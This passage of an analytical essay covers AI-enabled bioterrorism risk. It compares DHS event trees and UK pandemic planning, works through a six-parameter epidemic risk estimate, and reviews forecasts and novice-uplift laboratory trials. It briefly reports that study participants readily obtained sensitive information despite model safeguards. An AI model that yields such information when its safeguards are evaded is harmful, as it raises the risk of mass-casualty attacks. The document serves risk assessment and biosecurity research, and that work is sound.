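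min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − reduction(*d*, *a*, *m*)]

In the example above, it would pick the broader defence, because that leaves a worst case of 60 instead of 90. Another model is a game with uncertain stakes. The analyst doesn't know exactly how much damage each attack would do, so a computer draws many possible sets of figures, solves each one as a game and counts how often each choice is best. In the example, B might be worse than A in 40 draws out of 100. B might carry no weight in the other two models, which use average damage, until someone had defended against A.

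The committee thought none of these would be enough alone. It recommended using them in addition to event trees, and checking the results by having people play the terrorists and look for weaknesses the models had missed.

DHS had already objected to much of this in its technical review of a draft from January 2008 (DHS, 2008). It said that the intelligence analysts had considered what terrorists want when giving their probabilities, and that one of the committee's own members had defended this approach. It also said that most of the mathematical errors the draft reported were misunderstandings, and that the one real error had no effect on the results. A simpler analysis that DHS ran in parallel had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the rankings. DHS also cited a poll in which risk experts considered it reasonable, or at worst debatable, to assign probabilities to terrorists' decisions. It accepted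 many of the committee's other recommendations and had begun to adopt some.

The department's best objection was that the replacement models assume terrorists know which attack would do the most damage. DHS pointed out that even the US government can't always predict that, despite years of work. Terrorists would act on what they believed would happen, and they have goals besides damage. A model that always assumes they will choose the most damaging attack could lead a government to spend heavily on defending against plots that no group would attempt.

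The example can accommodate this objection. After the government defends against A, let *q* be the probability that the terrorists choose B. The expected damage is then

90*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 70*q*

The fixed model keeps *q* at 0.1 and gives 27, while the perfectly informed attacker has a *q* of 1 and gives 90. Defending A alone is better than the broader defence, which leaves 60, only if *q* is below about 0.57. So the government only has to judge whether terrorists are more or less likely than that to notice the new defence and switch, and intelligence analysts may be able to help with this.

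The department's other main argument doesn't answer the criticism. An analyst who considers a terrorist's aims may give a good estimate of what the terrorist will do today, but that estimate depends on today's defences, which the assessment was meant to help officials change. The analysts would have had to give new probabilities for every defence officials were considering. The agreement between the two rankings doesn't answer the criticism either, because it doesn't show how the rankings would change after the money was spent.

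This case supports the safety engineers' objection that people borrow techniques for settings that lack the conditions that made them work. The committee traced event trees to the analysis of engineered-system failures, random hazards and natural events such as storms, none of which react to a defence. The parts of the tree that covered processes that do not react, such as how a released agent harms people, remained usable. A developer assessing AI misuse can make the same mistake by adding a safeguard against one route and leaving the probabilities of the other routes unchanged, as if attackers would not switch.

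### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain's pandemic planners had the right specialists and faced no intelligent adversary, but their plan still failed. In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom*, which found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Before 2020, many people believed Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world, and the 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked it second.

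British officials planned for each major risk with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they considered plausible enough to prepare for. This gives hospitals, councils and police forces a single set of numbers to plan around and prevents them from preparing only for mild events. But the scenario also has to represent every other version of the risk, including versions that differ in kind as well as in size.

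The UK government's public *National Risk Register* of 2017 had separate entries for pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases. The second entry drew on recent outbreaks of two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, and of Ebola. These outbreaks had caused few or no cases in Britain.

| | Pandemic influenza, 2017 scenario | Emerging infectious disease, 2017 scenario | What Covid-19 did |
|---|---|---|---|
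| People ill | Up to half the population | Several thousand | Tens of millions infected |
| Deaths in the UK | 20,000 to 750,000 | Up to 100 | More than 235,000 by the end of 2023 |

Covid-19 was a new disease, like those in the second entry, but it spread on the scale described in the first. Planners had considered each of these features, but never together. Covid-19 caused far fewer deaths than the worst-case influenza scenario, so the scenarios had not understated how many people a pandemic could kill.

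The British government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, failed because it relied on features peculiar to influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. According to the strategy, officials could adapt it to other diseases, such as SARS. But Britain had stockpiled antiviral drugs for influenza that didn't work on a coronavirus, and it had no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing. The Inquiry found that the government largely abandoned the strategy when the pandemic came.

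The type of virus matters partly because the time between one infection and the next varies. Influenza usually passes from person to person within about three days, and the original strain of the Covid-19 virus took roughly twice as long. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and each patient infects two others. In a month, a virus that takes three days goes through ten rounds of infection, the last with 1,024 new cases. A virus that takes six days goes through five rounds, the last with 32. Health workers who could trace the contacts of 100 patients would be overwhelmed by the first virus but could keep up with the second. In practice, many people spread Covid-19 before they had symptoms, or without ever having any, which made tracing harder than this arithmetic suggests. Still, planners who judge tracing hopeless against influenza can't conclude from that alone that it is hopeless against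 a coronavirus.

The Inquiry concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, and it called the absence of such a scenario from the risk assessments a fundamental error. Good evidence from before 2020 supports this. SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. In 2015 a single traveller with MERS started an outbreak of 186 cases in South Korea, which then built up its capacity for testing and tracing. In February 2016 British officials held Exercise Alice, about a MERS outbreak, and it raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. Two years later the World Health Organization put SARS, MERS and an unknown "Disease X" on its list of research priorities.

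The planners had used base rates sensibly. Influenza had caused four pandemics since 1918, and no coronavirus was known to have caused any. Health authorities had also contained SARS, partly because its patients were most infectious when they were visibly ill. The Inquiry accepted that giving influenza priority was understandable, but not to the point of excluding almost everything else. A base rate can show which pandemic is most likely to come next, but not whether a plan for that one is enough. If planners had put the chance that the next pandemic would be influenza at 80 per cent, a plan that worked only for influenza would have left a 20 per cent chance of a pandemic for which they had no plan.

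The Inquiry recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk instead of relying on a single worst case. It also found that groupthink had weakened the scientific advice, and it wanted outsiders to challenge official plans regularly, much as the National Research Council had recommended for bioterrorism. Hindsight probably made the gap look more obvious in 2024 than it was in 2016. But the list of known coronaviruses was short, and planners could have checked the plan against one of them without imagining a new kind of threat.

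### Three errors with different remedies

At Asilomar, the decision-makers lacked knowledge that existed in a neighbouring field. DHS had the specialists, but it put their judgements into a method that works only if the hazard doesn't react. The British planners had specialists and a method suited to a disease, but they mistakenly let one member of a class represent all the others.

A remedy for one of these errors may not fix another, and can even make it worse. Davis's complaint suggests giving more weight to specialists from the older field. In Britain, influenza specialists already had great influence, and adding more would probably have strengthened the assumption that caused the trouble. Bacteriologists could not have told DHS how terrorists respond to a new vaccine. Advice to "consult domain experts" is therefore incomplete unless it identifies which steps of the scenario each expert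 knows about.

Planners could have looked for each error in advance. At Asilomar, someone could have listed the steps from an experiment to an epidemic and asked who in the room had worked on each. Anderson came close to this when he asked for a show of hands. DHS could have taken one probability from its tree, supposed the government had bought a new defence, and asked the analysts whether they would still give the same number. The British planners could have changed one feature of their scenario at a time, such as the type of virus or how soon patients become infectious, and checked whether the plan still worked. These checks don't require a record of past disasters, so people who build threat models for AI can use them too.

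The errors also skewed the assessments in different directions. The biologists at Asilomar probably overestimated the danger, DHS's method exaggerated how much a defence would achieve, and the British assessments left out a real danger. An assessor who knows only that a threat model uses an old framework can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

The cases do not consistently favour any one of the three positions on AI. Falmouth supports borrowing from older fields, and the DHS assessment supports the safety engineers. Covid-19 should caution people who emphasize novelty, because the plan failed even though the virus belonged to a known family. A framework's failure does not show that the threat was new in any important way.

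Three hand-picked cases can't show how often old frameworks fail. These three are well documented because people argued about them in public or many people died. Governments seldom set up an inquiry into a plan that worked, so a search through inquiries and published disputes will find mostly failures. If planners had extended old frameworks to new threats 100 times, a writer could have found three well-documented failures whether 5 or 60 of those attempts had failed. A writer looking for successes could have started with the Rasmussen reactor study, which identified weaknesses that later contributed to an accident.

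Choosing three cases at random would remove this bias but would still reveal little about the failure rate. Even if all three were failures, the method could still work more often than not. With a true failure rate of 37 per cent, three random cases would all be failures about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of occasions when planners applied an old framework to a new threat, compiled without regard to outcome, and a definition of failure settled beforehand. By some definitions Asilomar would count as a success, because the scientists paused, looked for evidence and relaxed the rules when they found it.

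## Extending bioterrorism expertise to AI, with a worked risk estimate

Many steps in a biological attack involve no AI, so an analyst could use existing expertise for those and make new estimates only for the steps that AI changes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for one scenario. Righetti, who works at the AI policy research institute GovAI, wanted to convert capability evaluation results into a yearly risk.

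### One scenario in six parameters

In the scenario, a "lone wolf" makes a known virus, releases it and starts an epidemic. A lone wolf is one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organization. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose epidemics because few other biological attacks could kill as many people, and lone wolves because they are among the least capable attackers today, which leaves AI the most room to help them. Righetti leaves states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person for separate analysis, so the estimate covers only part of the biological risk from AI.

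The risk is the product of six parameters:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

The first four have separate values for three groups: biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training, people with a first degree in a STEM subject ("graduates" in the table), and everyone else.

| Parameter | Main evidence | Without new AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money to try | Degree and wealth statistics | 150,000 biologists, 20 million graduates, 200 million others | Unchanged |
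| L: share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | Interviews, a survey, error rates in other skilled work | 20%, 1%, 0.05% | 40%, 11%, 1% |
| O: share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | Past plots and crimes, a survey | 65%, 26%, 26% | Unchanged |
| R: number per million who would try in a given year | Past plots, other rare violence, a survey | 0.3, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.3, 0.06, 0.02 |
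| E: chance that a release starts an epidemic | Interviews and earlier reviews | 20% | Unchanged |
| D: average deaths in such an epidemic | Natural epidemics | 2.5 million | Unchanged |

Righetti's summary table defines O as the share of attackers who "would still be caught or stopped", but the detailed chapter uses it as the share who succeed. The totals make sense only with the second definition.

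The evidence is best for the parameters at the start and end of the formula. Righetti takes American statistics on how many people earn each kind of degree and how much money they have, and scales them up to the whole world. For D, historians have records of epidemics going back to 1600. The parameters in between depend much more on judgement.

The specialists whom Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about L. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought that most novices could do it. Righetti found only one earlier numerical estimate, and also used a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. The survey's median answers imply a success rate of about 11 per cent for the biologists and 1 per cent for the graduates.

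L also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at how long past attackers had spent preparing, and checked the pattern against diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Of 100 people who put in a month of effort, about 32 would last three months and 8 would last a year. The median respondent gave the graduates a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months and 7 per cent after a year, so most would need longer than they are willing to spend. To make much difference, AI would have to speed up the first few months of learning, because most people would give up before slower help paid off.

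To estimate O, Righetti had to use crimes that have little in common except the need for planning. In one database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological agent got one. Eighteen of 23 elaborate robberies succeeded, but only two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target. The success rates range from 6 to 78 per cent. Righetti then raised the estimate, because anyone who has already mastered the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average plotter. This makes O a conditional probability, like those on the later branches of an event tree.

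R is the hardest parameter to estimate, and it illustrates the reference-class problem. Past attempts at biological and similar weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, while plots against American presidents suggest about 0.1, ten times that rate. Righetti chose a value between the two, 0.03, for the graduates. Public records also miss plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotters abandoned. They show about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

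The value of E comes largely from private conversations. Righetti multiplies together a 40 per cent chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks such a design and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads. The product is 16 per cent, which Righetti rounds up to 20. The supporting details stay private because they could help an attacker, so most readers have to take this parameter on trust.

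### From 0.15 to 1 per cent a year

Righetti defines the AI help by the results of two tests rather than by product name. In the first, a randomized trial, access to AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months. In the second, judges from the national security community rate attack plans graduates made with AI help at 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

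The first result raises L for the graduates from 1 to 11 per cent. Righetti also doubles L for the biologists, assuming that such a capable AI system would help them too, and doubles R for everyone except the biologists, because people may be more willing to try something they expect to work. Surprisingly, the second result leaves O unchanged. The few graduates who get through the laboratory work without AI are unusually able, so they also plan well. With AI, graduates of more ordinary ability get through too, and they would plan worse without help. Righetti assumes that the AI system's help with planning roughly cancels this out.

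A computer then draws values from the range for each parameter 100,000 times and multiplies them. The median chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent a year to 1.05 per cent, and median expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. The point values give nearly the same probabilities. For the graduates without AI help, for example, the yearly chance of causing an epidemic is

20,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.00000003 × 0.20 = 0.00031, or 0.031 per cent.

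The same calculation for each group gives:

| Group | Yearly chance of an epidemic without new AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.117% | 0.234% |
| Graduates | 0.031% | 0.686% |
| Others | 0.005% | 0.208% |
| Total | 0.153% | 1.128% |

The biologists are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the calculation, but without AI help they account for about three-quarters of the risk. With AI help, the graduates account for most of the risk.

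Nearly half of the increase comes from R. If AI made people more capable but no more willing to try, the total would reach only about 0.68 per cent. No test of an AI model can show whether people would become more willing, so a developer could measure L perfectly and still not know the size of the increase. Letting R change still improves on the American government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment, which kept terrorists' choices fixed when their circumstances changed.

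The step from the trial result to L is also open to question. Righetti adds the trial's ten percentage points directly to L, but L covers everyone who makes a serious start, and by Righetti's own figures only about a third of them last three months. If all the volunteers in a trial stay to the end, the same result might raise L for the graduates by about three points instead of ten. The total would then be about 0.7 per cent. But people who see early progress with an AI system's help may give up less quickly.

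Multiplying the point values, a 0.153 per cent annual chance of 2.5 million deaths, gives about 3,800 deaths a year, almost twice Righetti's figure of 2,000. They differ because 2.5 million is an average that includes rare, enormous epidemics, whereas 2,000 is the median of the simulated results. "Expected deaths" usually refers to the mean. If the simulated results follow a lopsided, lognormal distribution, as Righetti often assumes for the inputs, their mean is about four times the median both with and without AI. A government that weighs the cost of safeguards against the average number of lives saved should use the mean.

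Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that AI help on this scale would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which includes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The yearly figure is convenient for such comparisons, but it is an average. In about 99 years out of 100 this scenario would kill nobody, and in the remaining year it might kill millions. This is why Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence.

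### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. Righetti chose experts with differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. The reviewers could depart from the formula if they thought its result was wrong. The table gives medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

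| | Epidemic, without new AI help | Epidemic, with AI help | Deaths a year, without | Deaths a year, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

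The ranges with and without AI overlap heavily, but most of the uncertainty is about parameters that are the same in both cases, so the overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. If R is ten times higher than Righetti thinks, both results are ten times higher and the risk still rises sevenfold. The increase is therefore better supported than either estimate of the risk level, provided that AI passes the two tests.

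The reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own. Righetti accepts that this may have anchored them and offers the larger survey, whose respondents had not seen the numbers, as a complement. Although the medians agree, individuals disagreed, and some of their 90 per cent ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap. The six experts also differ from Righetti on how much difference AI makes, which is the question that matters most to a developer. Their median for yearly deaths rises by only 40 per cent with AI help, while Righetti's estimate rises sevenfold. The comparison is rough, because each median may come from a different expert, but it suggests that they were less convinced that AI would change the outcome.

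### Tacit knowledge as the main barrier

The experts' doubts fit a long-standing view in biosecurity that the need for hands-on skill keeps the number of possible attackers small. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the reasons: virologists spend years earning degrees, outsiders can hardly read the published research, and scientists need several approvals before they can work with the most dangerous pathogens and begin to acquire the tacit skills for handling them.

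In 2024 some researchers still considered the whole danger speculative. They could reasonably ask for a sound account of how an AI model would increase the risk, and then for evidence that it does so in practice. Righetti's estimate provides the account but not the evidence, since it shows what would follow if AI passed certain tests.

The belief in a tacit-knowledge barrier also explains why developers' tests have concentrated on novices. An experienced virologist already has the tacit knowledge, so the worry was that AI might substitute for it in someone who doesn't. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with its Claude Opus 4 model, a step it called precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop such weapons. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers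 gave a standard exercise with bacteria to Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience.

Righetti notes that many of the claims for a tacit-knowledge barrier draw on case studies from the 1980s and 1990s, and that some techniques have since become simpler and training easier to find. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, biologists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, make a stronger criticism in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They point out that people use "tacit knowledge" for any kind of know-how, from basic technique to an expert's intuition. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only foundational skills, and that biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

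This criticism comes from people within the older field who have the hands-on experience that the argument is about, and it doesn't depend on AI. If they are right, L was set too low, and AI would add less to the risk than Righetti estimates, even though the total risk would be higher. For example, a gain of ten percentage points makes a graduate with a 1 per cent chance of success eleven times as likely to succeed, but a graduate with a 5 per cent chance only three times as likely.

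Other evidence suggests that people sometimes blamed tacit knowledge for failures that had another cause. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined transcripts from a 2025 trial in which novices with AI had not clearly outperformed those without it. They found that the AI models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice on the same matters. Developers can correct bad advice with their next model, whereas people can acquire tacit knowledge only through practice. An analyst who attributed the novices' failure entirely to missing skill could therefore overestimate how long L will stay low.

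AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks that can be done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, on tasks that took up to 13 hours. Four sets of tasks had results from experts who used only the internet, and novices with AI did better than those experts on three. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

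Such results can't simply replace L, because answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out. But they do show that reading the literature and designing a procedure, which biosecurity planners could once treat as a barrier in its own right, is now a low barrier for someone with a current AI model.

### Biologists as the threat

The AI models in that study often did better alone than the novices who were using them, apparently because the novices didn't know how to get the best out of the models or couldn't tell which answers to trust. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against tests that concentrate on novices, because a trained biologist might gain more from the same model. Experts know what to ask and can recognize a good answer, so they should benefit first. By the time a trial shows that novices can do the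 laboratory work with AI help, experts may have been benefiting for much longer, and a developer that waits for the novices' result before adding safeguards would act too late.

Righetti's figures partly support this argument. Biologists already account for most of the estimated risk without AI help, although they are a tiny group. There is also a precedent for a trained attacker, since the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, was an anthrax researcher. But there is a limit to how much AI can add if biologists only make known viruses, because one in five of them can already do so. Suppose that AI made every one of the 150,000 succeed both in the laboratory and outside it. The yearly chance of an epidemic from this group would be

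150,000 × 0.0000003 × 0.20 = 0.009, or 0.9 per cent.

This extreme case is about as bad as Righetti's whole AI scenario, in which most of the risk comes from people without a doctorate. The numbers therefore don't justify ignoring either group.

The case for testing experts is stronger if AI helps them do something new. In a further scenario, Righetti supposes that AI or other technology also helps people identify a virus with the potential to cause a pandemic like Covid-19. The number of people who can make a virus stays the same, and the chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, from 1.05 to 1.3 per cent a year. But average deaths in an epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million, and expected deaths reach about 52,000 a year. This scenario changes the parameters E and D, which the main scenario holds fixed. Tests of whether novices can follow a known procedure would not detect these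 changes.

Direct evidence about experts is hard to find. The Los Alamos exercise and the computer-based trial both recruited novices, so neither measured how much a trained biologist gains from AI. Developers have given experts some attention, however. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) quotes an OpenAI framework that classed a model as a "critical" risk if, among other things, it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's recent tests also go beyond help for beginners. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments run by seven academics. In another, the model has to develop new methods in computational biology.

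These tests measure abilities that a working biologist would value, so they are more relevant to E and D than a virology quiz is, but they don't supply a value for either. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review that focuses on the gap between such scores and real-world risk. Righetti tried to bridge the same gap for novices. Using the experts' scores in the same way would first require deciding how much an accurate prediction about an experiment changes what an attacker could make.

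### AI agents that use biological tools

Biosecurity analysts at first expected two kinds of AI to add risk in different ways. Chatbots would "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge that specialists already had. AI models trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design things that nobody could design before. This distinction was useful because each kind of AI had a typical user, so assessors could test it with that user in mind.

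In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that AI agents are blurring this division. An agent can write code and carry out a long series of steps, including running a specialized biological model. A novice can therefore use a tool that once required training in computational biology, and an expert can test far more designs. RAND, an American research institute, has examined an early stage of this process by testing whether seven agents could choose suitable biological tools for a task and studying how the agents worked with two of those tools.

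Testing each part of a system separately may miss what the parts can do together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) makes this point for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers. An agent might know too little biology to be dangerous, and a biological model might be too hard for most people to operate, so each would pass its own assessment even though the combination could be dangerous. Safety engineers have seen the same problem in accidents where every component worked as intended.

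Agents also weaken the assumption that L and E are separate. In Righetti's main scenario, AI makes more people able to carry out the laboratory work, but the viruses they choose from stay the same. If an agent can also help the same people with the design, L and E rise together. If AI tripled both, to use invented figures, risk would increase ninefold, but an analyst who changed only L would find a threefold increase.

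But good software may not be enough to design a dangerous virus. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training a version of AlphaFold cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The data it learned from cost about $12 billion and took scientists decades to collect. If harmful abilities need new data of that kind, agents that write excellent code won't make much difference. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong constraint, though probably more for some biological problems than for others.

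They also expect physical controls to last better than software safeguards. A person who has designed something on a computer still has to obtain genetic material, and companies that sell it can check orders and customers. Biosecurity specialists have worked on such checks for years, so their expertise carries over well here. This also means O deserves more attention than it gets in the AI scenario, where it stays fixed. Governments can change O by making the checks stricter, but they have little direct influence over how quickly AI models improve.

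### Starting from dangerous research

Pannu and colleagues draw on the older field by starting from types of research rather than from an attacker. Biologists and policymakers have spent decades identifying "dual-use research of concern", meaning research with legitimate purposes that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. The resulting American policy lists kinds of experiment that need extra review, such as those that could make a pathogen spread more easily. Pannu and colleagues ask of each category whether an AI model could do or speed up the same work. Only one of the AI abilities they gave as examples had been fully achieved and confirmed when they wrote.

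They recommend testing for abilities rather than knowledge of particular pathogens. Governments have often regulated biology with lists of named organisms, which are clear and easy to enforce. But a list can't include an organism that doesn't exist yet, and it may give people a false sense of security. Biosecurity experts recognized this more than a decade before anyone applied it to AI. Britain's influenza plan offers a similar lesson, since it failed because planners treated one virus as representative of the others.

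Pannu and colleagues are equally wary of tests built around particular threat scenarios. They cite an American expert panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. Righetti's method, by contrast, depends on choosing one scenario and following it through to its outcome. The two approaches suit different decisions. A developer deciding what to test before a release should look for a broad range of dangerous abilities, because it can't know which one an attacker would want. To decide how much a safeguard is worth, the developer needs a probability and a number of deaths, which a list of abilities doesn't provide.

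The borrowed categories also have limits, because scientists drew them up for laboratory experiments. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that a biological AI model needs different tests from a chatbot. To check whether a design works, researchers would normally have to make it, which could cause the accident they want to prevent. The US government has therefore asked for harmless substitutes. But evaluators have to show that success with the substitute predicts success with the dangerous version, and they can't check this directly without taking the same risk.

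Unlike traditional biosafety officers, who mostly deal with common accidents that harm few people, Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to begin with possible pandemics, including accidental ones. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that assessments of AI have focused too much on deliberate misuse. If AI lets more people attempt ambitious experiments, some will be hobbyists or staff at poorly equipped laboratories who mean no harm but lack safety training.

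A threat model for such accidents would keep much of Righetti's formula but not R. In the main scenario, AI raises the number of people who could make a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the risk stays near 1 per cent a year only because almost none of them would want to start an epidemic, which is no protection against accidents. The analyst would need to know how many people work with dangerous organisms and how often they make serious mistakes, and could start with biosafety specialists' records of laboratory accidents. However, those records come mostly from trained staff in supervised laboratories, and the accident rate among newcomers using AI could be quite different.

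## How well experts and forecasters predicted what AI would do

Analysts rely on specialists when records are missing, as they are for newcomers using AI. In 2025, researchers could check some of the specialists' forecasts. An AI model took a virology test that biologists had recently made forecasts about, and a nonprofit organisation ran a laboratory trial whose results 77 people had tried to predict.

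### A forecast about a virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes the survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters that Righetti used to estimate laboratory success. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert estimated a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios about what AI models might be able to do by early 2026. In the scenario where AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, their median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent. The generalists' answers were similar.

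The test has 322 questions, some with images, and most are about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. They cover methods that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and leave out openly hazardous material. Virologists with internet access averaged only about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, says it covers tacit as well as textbook knowledge, though a written test can cover only tacit knowledge that people can put into words.

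OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey, although most of the people surveyed thought AI would not do so until after 2030. It scored about 44 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. A year later, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent, more than any specialist who had taken the test. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks in tests of this kind no longer provide useful information, and that recent models have improved mostly on the difficult ones.

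An error of five years about a test score matters because the experts had tied their estimate of the risk to it. If M means that AI matches the top team by early 2026, then

P(epidemic) = P(epidemic | M) × P(M) + P(epidemic | not M) × P(not M)

A forecaster who gave the two median answers, 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent given M, can't consistently have thought M more than 20 per cent likely, because 20 per cent of 1.5 per cent is already 0.3 per cent. When M came true, their estimate should have risen fivefold.

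Specialists don't seem to have reacted that way. After o3's result was public, the institute asked a panel of 77 people about a very similar event in 2028, and the median was 0.3 per cent again. The panel was different, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have made the answer slightly higher. A likely explanation is that people saw matching top virologists as a sign of great practical ability when it was a distant prospect, but thought it meant less once a model had done it and little else had changed. If so, a forecast of what people will believe after a milestone is a poor substitute for asking them again once it has been reached.

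The same survey contains another sign that the experts read too much into the test. They also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, which is the kind of practical help a test score is supposed to indicate. Their median risk estimate was 1.25 per cent, slightly lower than for the test score, though the difference may be noise.

In the influenza scenario, the median risk estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent if the most capable models stayed proprietary and resisted attempts to get round their safeguards, and if the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The lower estimate depends on all of them being in place, however, and developers already publish capable models that anyone can download.

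### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI models. A statistician then randomly assigned 76 of them to work with the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

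Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA into a plasmid, and produce a virus that can't reproduce by itself and is fairly safe to study. They also had a warm-up task in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

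Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

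The trial was too small partly because its designers shared the general optimism about novices. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its nine successes are too few to prove that AI gave no help.

There were signs that AI helped with individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance for the whole group, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, at 80 per cent against 62. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them. A pooled analysis of all five tasks, which the researchers devised after seeing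 the results, suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range for that estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect but excludes a fivefold one.

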